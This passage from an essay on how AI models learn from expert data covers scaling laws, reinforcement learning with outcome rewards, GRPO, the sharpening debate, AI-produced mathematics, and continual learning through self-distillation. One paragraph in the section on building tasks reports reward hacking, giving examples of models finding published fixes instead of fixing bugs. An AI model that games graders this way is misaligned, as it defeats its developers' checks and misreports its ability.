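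Patel's second reply bears more directly on expert data. Even if pre-training only makes up for evolution, he argues, a pre-trained model should learn new skills with as little instruction as an educated adult needs. Someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. He says AIs do, but offers no measurement of this. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives counterexamples: leading models often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, and can use new software after reading its manual once. But a model loses this knowledge when the text is no longer in its context. Models seem to learn quickly within one session but slowly when the learning has to last, and expert data is mostly used for the slower kind.

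Other critics say that Patel's count leaves out everything people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this data would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, shrinking the gap to a factor of roughly 100 to 10,000. He answers that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra data can't be what makes people intelligent. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety and the brain, makes the same point in a reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, where he recalls that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data.

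This seems right about the amount of data. If someone can lose almost all of it and think just as well, most of it wasn't needed. But people may still need some experience of acting on the world, which blind and deaf people get through touch and movement.

### Why larger models would not close the gap

Larger models learn more from each example, and the brain is larger than any model. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, against roughly 5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for today's leading systems. Perhaps, then, people learn from less because their brains are bigger. Patel tests this idea with the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to several hundred training runs in 2022:

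L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and A, B, α and β are estimated constants. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from having too little data.

Suppose a developer has divided its computing power between size and data in the best way. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less data. At the best split this swap gains nothing, which requires

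α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term disappears, and the error stays the same if the data term grows to fill its place. The smaller dataset D′ that achieves this satisfies

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

so the saving in data is

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, rounded to α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8.5, so Patel's "factor of ~10" is about right. A model twenty times larger, which on his figures would match the brain, would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5.

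Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt much of the data behind the original constants from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents give a saving of 7.1. The form of the law is also doubtful. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it makes systematic errors when a model has very little or very much data for its size. Their alternative raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k. Two models still have the same error whenever those sums are equal, so k does not change the formula for the saving. The table applies the formula to several published fits.

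| Fit | α | β | Largest possible saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla exponents, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues' law, fitted to their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues' law, fitted to 302 earlier runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Chinchilla law, fitted to the same 302 runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |

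Patel is right that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, but his starting point matters more. He assumes a model with the best balance of size and data, while developers often train smaller models on far more text because these are cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the excess at up to 100 times. For a model trained on 100 times the best amount of data for its size, the original exponents imply that a larger model could cut the data needed by a factor of about 140, rather than 8.5. That is far below 100,000, but it overlaps with the low end of the gap when sensory data is counted.

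All these numbers come from extrapolating the law well beyond the evidence. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their main fit because the errors on those runs were unusually high. By Patel's figures, a person has about two words for every million synapses, and nobody has trained a language model with a ratio of tokens to parameters anywhere near that low.

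The law also assumes a fixed training method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments with limited data and ample computing power. The researchers trained on the same text repeatedly, discouraged memorisation, made the models larger, and combined the predictions of several models. At 200 million tokens, about as much language as Patel's young adult has encountered, they estimate that these changes combined could match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. Part of that saving comes from larger models, so it can't simply be multiplied by 8.5.

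A more basic limitation for expert data is that the law describes average error on general text. It doesn't predict how many due-diligence memos a trained model needs before it can write a good one. In a slightly more relevant test from the same experiments, the researchers gave an existing model extra mathematical text, and their methods needed 17.5 times less of it than ordinary continued training. So size alone probably can't make models learn as people do, but better methods could help them learn considerably more from each expert's work.

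### Recording people at work

Forethought accepts that today's models would need a huge amount of data to automate the economy, but argues that developers won't be using today's learning methods by then. Davidson expects AI systems that have taken over AI research to invent a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person, so AI would need no more examples of a job than a human trainee does. Collecting those examples would be fairly easy. In each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, producing about 333 years of experience.

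Recording a thousand people full time for four months in each of the 923 American occupations would involve 923,000 people, well under 1% of the country's workers. It would produce about 670,000 hours of recordings per occupation. With present methods, that would probably achieve little in the harder jobs. Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't taught robots to do complex, open-ended tasks, so the plan depends almost entirely on the better algorithm.

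Davidson is optimistic because learning methods transfer between fields even when trained models don't. The method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero can train a network to master either chess or Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Some learning methods already need little experience, at least in games. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes EfficientZero V2, which beat the average human score across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, though it did badly on some long games where rewards were rare. Another system, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training.

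Dreamer 4 is the closest thing so far to learning a job from recordings. But its recordings came with labels marking events in the game, which showed when an attempt had succeeded. A recording of the due-diligence lawyer shows her sending a memo, but not whether her advice was good, which may not be clear for years. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved.

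Reed objects that even an efficient learning algorithm is useless where there is no data. Recording people at work partly answers this objection, but only for work that people already do. A recording shows what the lawyer opened and typed, but not why she went back to clause 14. Recordings that each last four months also can't show a three-year lawsuit from beginning to end, even if they add up to 333 years of experience. A learner as good as a person might piece the stages together from different cases, or it might need a mentor to explain them, as trainees do.

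Getting permission may be harder than making the recordings. Forethought says AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. A firm that shares its methods risks training an AI that its competitors can also use. Davidson suggests AI companies could pay more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in their own shares. He gives more emphasis to exclusive deals, in which an AI learns from one firm's data and works only for that firm. He concedes that firms may not trust such promises, that employees may refuse to train their replacements, and that there may be legal obstacles. But he thinks that once one firm in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others will find it hard not to follow. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in such industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

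Exclusive deals would solve the confidentiality problem but give up most of the pooled data. A law firm with 40 deal lawyers would record about 13 years of experience in four months, not 333, and would need more than eight years to reach 333. If the new algorithm needs no more experience than a person, 13 years is plenty, since many lawyers make partner with less. If it needs even twenty times as much, few firms could train it on their own data alone, and their reluctance to share would seriously limit what AI can learn.

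## The view that models can learn past their teachers from outcomes

A recording of a lawyer at work teaches a model to copy what she does, including her mistakes. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems can surpass their teachers by learning from the results of their own actions. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They agree with Davidson that human data is running short as a source of improvement, at least in mathematics, coding and science. Davidson expects progress to slow when that happens, but they expect learning from results to take over and produce superhuman ability in many fields.

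Part of their evidence is out of date. They wrote in April 2025 that progress from imitation alone was "demonstrably slowing", but pre-training has since picked up again. Their main argument doesn't depend on whether the supply of data is running out, because it is about what a model can learn from an expert at all.

### Opinions and results

In much paid expert work, an expert reads an answer and decides whether it is good before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. They say it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on a model's performance, because the model can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. Suppose the due-diligence model drafts an unusual warranty that would protect the buyer better than the standard one. If the lawyer distrusts it and marks it down, the model learns to stop writing it.

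They would rather use grounded rewards, which are scores based on what happens after the model acts. A chef can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but the people who eat the cake have better evidence. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. By this standard, a rubric is still prejudgement, even when a computer applies it. The final score of a game is a grounded reward, and a program's behaviour when it runs comes close.

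Games provide the clearest precedent. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and its only feedback was which side had won. AlphaZero extended the method to chess, and Silver and Sutton say it found fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play both games. They concede that such systems never moved beyond simulators with exact scores to open-ended problems. Language models could handle a much wider range of tasks, but they learned mostly by imitating people.

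DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from January 2025, combined the two approaches. DeepSeek took a pre-trained language model and gave it problems with checkable answers, without first training it on worked solutions. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker. Both systems became known for their results on competition problems, whose answers people already knew. These results showed that a model could learn a lot with little teaching, but not that it could surpass the experts.

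### How a model can pass its teachers

As Davidson also argues, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The lawyer may need two days to find clause 14 among two thousand documents, but she can confirm it in a minute once the model points to it. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries. Anyone who can recognise the success can then train the model on it.

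A model can outperform its individual teachers without outcome data by averaging their judgments. Suppose 70% of tide-mill assessors would judge correctly whether a given gear wheel is cracked, and the rest err for unrelated reasons. The majority verdict of five assessors would be right 84% of the time, and that of 25 assessors 98% of the time. A model trained on everyone's reports learns roughly how common each verdict is. If it picks verdicts at random in those proportions, it is about as accurate as one assessor, but if it always gives the most common verdict, it performs more like a panel. Averaging doesn't correct errors that the assessors share. If they all learned from a textbook that ignores hairline cracks, more of their reports won't help the model detect those cracks, but a record of which wheels later broke would.

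A model can also think for longer and then learn to reach the better answer quickly, as in Davidson's example of the memo that takes an hour. AlphaGo Zero did this throughout its training. It searched through possible continuations before each move, and its network learned to favour the moves that the search ranked highest. The improved network then made later searches more accurate. The results of finished games corrected the network's mistakes. Without a check like this, a model that trains on its own longer thinking may just become more confident in its errors.

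### One step of training

A common RL method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, shows how a model can learn from results alone. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a reward r. The method then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the due-diligence model makes eight attempts to calculate the revenue at risk. A program scores each attempt 1 if the figure is right and 0 if it is wrong, and two attempts succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

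| Successes out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Each success gets | Each failure gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no successes | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no failures |

Training reinforces a success most strongly when successes are rare. When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every value is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. The calculation doesn't use an expert's answer, so it works the same way after the model has become better than the expert.

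The method also gives every word of a successful attempt the same +1.73, so if the model misread three leases on its way to the right figure, training reinforces the misreadings too. These accidental rewards should average out over many groups, but that takes a lot of attempts.

Hard tasks often give no training signal because every attempt fails. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail every attempt in 85% of groups of eight attempts, but in only 27% of groups of 64. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

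### What more computing power buys

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one AI chip. That was 3.75% of the computing power of its pre-training, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much RL for its o3 model as for o1. To find out what such increases buy, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models, mostly on mathematics problems. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

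R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_C is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours, R_0 is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the point where the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their best recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.61. Suppose a run with that ceiling has a starting success rate of 0.25, a midpoint of 5,000 hours and a B of 2, all three invented for this example. The model would solve 43% of problems after 5,000 hours, 54% after 10,000, 59% after 20,000 and 60% after 40,000. The last doubling adds 20,000 hours and raises the success rate by about one and a half percentage points.

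Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, on a model with eight billion parameters, and it closely matched the next 50,000. The ceiling depends heavily on the set-up. A more precise number format in the model's last layer raised one ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer reasoning also raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL computing power.

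Each curve therefore describes one model practising one set of problems with one method. In the mathematics runs, the models worked repeatedly through about 52,000 problems, and the researchers tested them on another 1,000 from the same collection. The researchers left the effect of more training problems to future work. That is probably the most important question for expert data, since experts would supply better problems.

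Newer experiments make the ceiling look less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of computing power brings the same gain, with no ceiling. Both laws fitted the first 200 training steps about equally well. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, while one also trained on coding levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A developer partway through a run may therefore be unable to tell reliably whether a ceiling is near.

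Pre-training also affects the results of RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the better a model predicts text after pre-training, the better it performs after a given amount of RL. For the smallest models, the only ones with enough data to fit the S-curve, pre-training also predicted the ceiling on performance from RL.

### Building tasks that are hard to cheat

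Computing power is useful only if somebody has built good tasks. The builder often begins by copying the software that people use for the job. Barber and Denain put the price at about $20,000 for a copy of a website and about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Experts then write the tasks and graders. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. If the model never succeeds at a task, another expert may try it without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible.

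Cheap tasks can cost more than they save. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during RL, so a badly made $200 task can waste twelve times its price in computing power. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many of the copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

Their interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution, or find the fix in a later version of the code that the builder forgot to remove. One founder said making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking.

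Harder tasks need more reliable graders. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, only about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. But if it is right once in a thousand attempts, about 91% of the accepted answers are wrong, and RL will mostly reinforce mistakes. A grader that works well on expert-level problems can therefore fail on harder ones unless it is nearly perfect. Proof checkers are unusually valuable because they come close to that standard.

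### Whether RL adds new ability

Several researchers suspect that RL only makes a model choose more reliably among things it could already do, which they call sharpening. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@k at high k shows which problems it can solve at all. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL improved results when models had few attempts. With many attempts, the base model (the model before RL) solved more problems.

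An invented test with two problems shows how this happens. The base model solves the first problem in 50% of attempts and the second in 1%. RL raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero, because the model no longer uses the unusual approach that the second problem needs. Pass@1 rises from about 26% to about 48%. But pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%, because the base model nearly always solves the second problem at least once in 256 attempts and the RL-trained model never does.

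*What Broke & Why* (2026) found this pattern in a version of Qwen3, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can do, but that is a broad claim to base on one model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also supports sharpening. It found that replacing a few tokens in the base model's output preserved most of the accuracy gained from RL, so the base and RL-trained models seem to differ in relatively few token choices.

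Other studies have found some increases in pass@k at large k. Cheng and colleagues saw lower pass@1024 in most of their comparisons, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, argue for sharpening even though pass@256 in their experiment rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The base model could already solve nearly everything, which supports their view, but the rise is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

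Some of the disagreement comes from differences in training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when a model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but pass@1 and pass@32 both improved when RL started directly from a partly pre-trained model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model couldn't solve became solvable during RL. It argues that continued training on problems the model can already solve reduces the variety of its answers, so pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve new problems.

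Pass@k is also a doubtful measure at high k. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model that answers correctly once in 1,024 attempts may have been lucky. Cheng and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who found that comparisons can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer.

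Even if the sharpening view is right, the ceiling is the best the base model can do, not expert level, and the base model has learned from far more people than any expert has. Gains from sharpening can also compound across the steps of a task. If a task takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps.

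### Mathematics beyond the experts

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this view because no expert can have taught a model the answer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

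The 372 groups amount to about 9% of the problems. The model may have solved a larger share, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims full solutions in 63% of the groups and special cases in another 27%.

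Verification was far from complete. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. When they wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification.

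A Lean proof can also prove something other than what the paper describes. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined the solution OpenAI published in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution.

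Human experts have worked through at least one major result from October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The result is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. But its manuscript isn't typical of the collection, because OpenAI departed from its usual procedure to get the result and people edited the text.

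The strongest case came later, from another company. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof about a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had failed to find an accepted proof for more than 160 years, so the problem was far harder to solve than the proof was to check.

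But Claude had human help. In a letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he guided the work to a promising setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. Claims of originality also need checking. In August OpenAI had announced ten results by an earlier model, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

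These proofs are good evidence that AI can now produce some mathematics that experts had not, at least with an expert's help, but weaker evidence about how it learned to do so. OpenAI hasn't even named the model behind the 722 manuscripts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its skill came from RL and how much from the mathematics it was trained on. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

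### Work that can't be repeated

Mathematics and coding let a model try the same problem repeatedly. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calls such fields "grindable" and argues that repetition matters as much as having a checkable result. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same software with the same missing feature and compare what happens. Because models learn so little from each attempt, he doubts they can make much progress without this kind of practice.

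He uses this to explain why AI has been slow to learn to operate ordinary software and websites. It is easy to check whether an order went through, but a developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity, an AI company, over its shopping tool. Developers have to build copies of websites instead, and good copies are expensive. Patel acknowledges other causes. Good visual data is scarcer in pre-training, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

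He expects this obstacle to be removed fairly soon, because AI systems that are good at coding will be able to build the copies. He sees starting a business, winning a lawsuit and getting a candidate elected as harder cases. Results take months or years, and nobody can go back to the start and try something else. GRPO needs at least two attempts at the same task, but a real lawsuit allows only one. People can only guess what would have happened if either side had appealed, settled or called a different witness.

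Developers can avoid the wait by having experts score the work immediately, as when a lawyer grades a trial strategy in an afternoon. But that is prejudgement again, which by Silver and Sutton's own argument brings back the ceiling. Their case is strongest where results are quick and easy to get and hard to fake, and much weaker for the advice that many senior professionals sell. They accept part of this, noting that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight.

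They suggest that a system could learn a model of the world and plan by predicting the consequences of its actions. Patel has a similar idea that he calls dreaming, in which an AI builds simulations of its work and practises in them. The original EfficientZero already does this in Atari, playing dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. Patel considers the wider version much more speculative, because a law court is far harder to simulate than an Atari game. A model trained on simulated trials would learn to persuade the simulated judge, so whoever built the simulation would first need to know a good deal about real judges.

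## The view that the next gains come from learning on the job

People learn much of what they know about their jobs by doing them. A litigator learns what a particular judge is like mostly by appearing in front of her, and a new deal lawyer has to find out which partner wants the conclusion on page one, which client ignores warnings about leases, and whose spreadsheets always contain last year's figures. A data company can't hire anyone to write this down in advance, because it differs from firm to firm and outsiders don't know it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI developers are throwing away their most valuable data, which appears only when people use the models. He wants continual learning, in which a model learns from its use after release and retains what it learns.

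Patel says that 30% to 50% of a developer's computing power goes to serving users, and that this work currently does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet serving users reveals what happens inside the organisations that use AI, what they want from it, and which mistakes it keeps making. If models could learn from this, experts would still teach them, but by correcting them during ordinary work, so the supply of expert data would grow every working day.

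Some researchers at AI companies agree. Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) that training before release can never cover the variety of real work, while use after release supplies virtually unlimited experience. Jessy Lin, a co-founder of the start-up Engram, says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that difficulty understanding new contexts limits models' usefulness more than a lack of raw intelligence does. Engram works on memory and continual learning, so she has a commercial interest in this view.

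### Whether longer context would be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that models need continual learning. A model can already learn from its context, the text available to it during a session. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that models adapt very well within a context of a million tokens, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the difficulty of running them. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he sees the gap between human and machine learning as an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

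Patel takes this seriously. People often say that a new employee needs six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of text per working day, six months, or about 125 working days, would come to 3.75 million tokens. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. At that rate, six months of work would take up about 1.2 terabytes, more than eight times the size of the model itself.

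Newer designs can store context much more compactly, and Patel doubts memory is the main obstacle. He worries more about how well models use long contexts. Amodei told him that a model trained only on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel also thinks people get better at their jobs by compressing experience into intuitions, and that keeping every detail would hinder them.

A model could write notes for itself instead. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could work much like learning on the job, without changing the model's weights (its adjustable numbers). Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each student try the instrument once and leave notes for the next student, who has never played.

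The comparison fits skills better than facts. A note to "put the conclusion first" would probably work well. A note to "slow down when a lease looks careless" would help less, because the model would still have to recognise carelessness. Much of what a new employee learns is as simple as the first instruction, so notes may help more than Patel suggests.

### On-policy self-distillation

For knowledge that doesn't fit into notes, Patel's leading candidate is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose the due-diligence model has worked at a law firm for a month, and its context contains forty memos with the partners' corrections. The method moves what it has learned into its weights in four steps:

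1. The developer uses the model with the month's context as the teacher, and the same model without that context as the student.
2. The student receives a folder of contracts and writes its own memo.
3. The teacher goes through the student's memo token by token. At each point it calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible next token, given the partners' corrections.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

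"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts, so the teacher corrects mistakes the student really makes. Dong and colleagues measure the difference between the two at each point as

D = Σ p_S × ln(p_S / p_T)

where p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to a token, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Training reduces the average of D over the whole answer.

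Suppose the student has a 90% chance of opening its memo with the company's history and a 10% chance of opening with clause 14. The teacher has learned that the partner wants the main risk first, so its chances are 20% for the history and 80% for clause 14. If each opening is a single token, D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Where the partners' corrections make no difference, the student's and teacher's probabilities match and D is zero. Training therefore concentrates on the choices that the month's experience would change.

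A pass-or-fail reward gives much less information, at most one bit for the whole memo, and a method like GRPO applies the same number to every token. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, says it is getting harder to tell which decisions led to the reward, because attempts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. For a 2,000-token memo, self-distillation gives the student 2,000 comparisons with the teacher, and nobody has to build a grader.

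But the teacher's judgement can be no better than what it learned from the session. If the teacher wrongly infers from one irritable email that the partner hates tables, training will pass that mistake on to the student in detail. A pass-or-fail result from the real world carries little information, but it can show that the teacher is wrong. Patel also notes that after the student makes an error, the rest of its attempt follows from that error and the teacher's feedback becomes less useful. He thinks developers could fix this by having the teacher rewrite the attempt from that point.

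### What the experiments found

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested the method with expert demonstrations as the teacher's extra context. They taught a seven-billion-parameter model to answer science questions, use software tools and reason about medical cases, one skill after another. The model kept its earlier skills, while ordinary fine-tuning quickly damaged them. They also taught it about natural disasters that happened after its original training. With their method, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after fine-tuning.

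This experiment used expert data better but still needed it. The teacher solved every tool-use problem when its context included an expert's answer to the same question, and 42% when it didn't. A model learning on the job would often have to work out the right answer from much vaguer evidence.

Dong and colleagues had small models play two simple puzzle games, without expert answers or knowledge of the rules, and then write down general lessons from the results. In one game, a model had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. It succeeded 7.3% of the time at first, 23.8% with its own lessons in context, and 31.1% after self-distillation, when the lessons were no longer in context. With lessons from a larger model, it reached only 22.7% after self-distillation. The researchers suggest that the larger model's strategies may have been beyond the smaller model's ability. The lake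 was a three-by-three grid with two holes, a much simpler setting than a law firm.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, Monash University and ByteDance, 2026) reports a more realistic test. A model tried to solve each of 749 software tasks several times and kept a record of each attempt. At each point in a record, a teacher that had seen the whole record proposed a better next action, and the student learned to predict it. This required no further attempts at the tasks.

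| Method | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the records | 8.0% |
| Standard RL, with 9.6 times as many practice attempts | 17.7% |
| Distillation from the records | 51.4% |
| Records kept in context | 76.4% |

Distillation kept about 65% of the improvement the model got from having the records in context. The researchers tested the model on tasks it had practised, so much of this gain may come from remembering particular repairs. On 494 new tasks, its success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%. Remembering particular cases is useful to a firm whose work is repetitive, but it isn't general skill.

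Gou and colleagues' method also differs from the one Patel describes, because the student learned from the teacher's actions. When they tried the on-policy version on two text adventure games, it kept only 9.1% and 0.4% of the improvement, while their own method kept 96.7% and 98.4%. They think the student rarely reached the situations where the teacher's knowledge would have helped. Dong and colleagues found the opposite on the frozen lake, where the on-policy version learned more and forgot less. The difference may come from the tasks, since a student is much more likely to find good moves by chance on a tiny grid than in a long adventure game. These results support distilling experience more than they support any one way of doing it.

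### Practising in a simulation

Patel's more speculative idea is dreaming, in which models would practise their work in simulations they build themselves, as EfficientZero does with Atari games. He imagines a user ending the day with a command that uses a lot of computing power to write practice tasks based on that day's work. The model would train on these tasks overnight, so computing power would make up for scarce experience.

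Small errors in a simulation build up. If a simulator gets each step right 98% of the time, a simulation of 100 steps has a 13% chance of being error-free. Gou and colleagues tested simulations of text games in which a language model invented the game's responses. On one game, distillation kept 19.2% of the improvement from experience when the teacher practised in long simulations, 68.1% with very short ones, and 86.7% with no simulation. Across five games, short simulations did worse on average than no simulation, although they did much better on one game.

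Simulating a workplace is harder still because it contains people. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who describe how Cursor trains its coding model in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A simulated partner poses the same problem as a simulated judge, because the model is trying to learn why the real partner rejects memos. Practice in simulation could help the model apply what it has already learned about her, but it can't reveal preferences she hasn't shown yet.

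### Results from physical experiments

Physical experiments can supply information that no expert has. A chemist can suggest a new battery material, but somebody has to make and test it to find out how well it works. A laboratory that records its failures as well as its successes could give a model data that goes beyond published science and what experts could write from memory.

Efficient learning is very important when each experiment takes a long time. If one test takes a day on one machine, RL with eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems would take 8,000 days, or about 22 years. The 9.6-fold saving that Gou and colleagues found in software would cut this to a little over two years if it also applied to batteries, but their experiments don't show that it would, since they involved no physical tests. Faulty measurements could also lead the model to a wrong conclusion about a material,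 and faster learning wouldn't fix that.

### Cursor's learning from users

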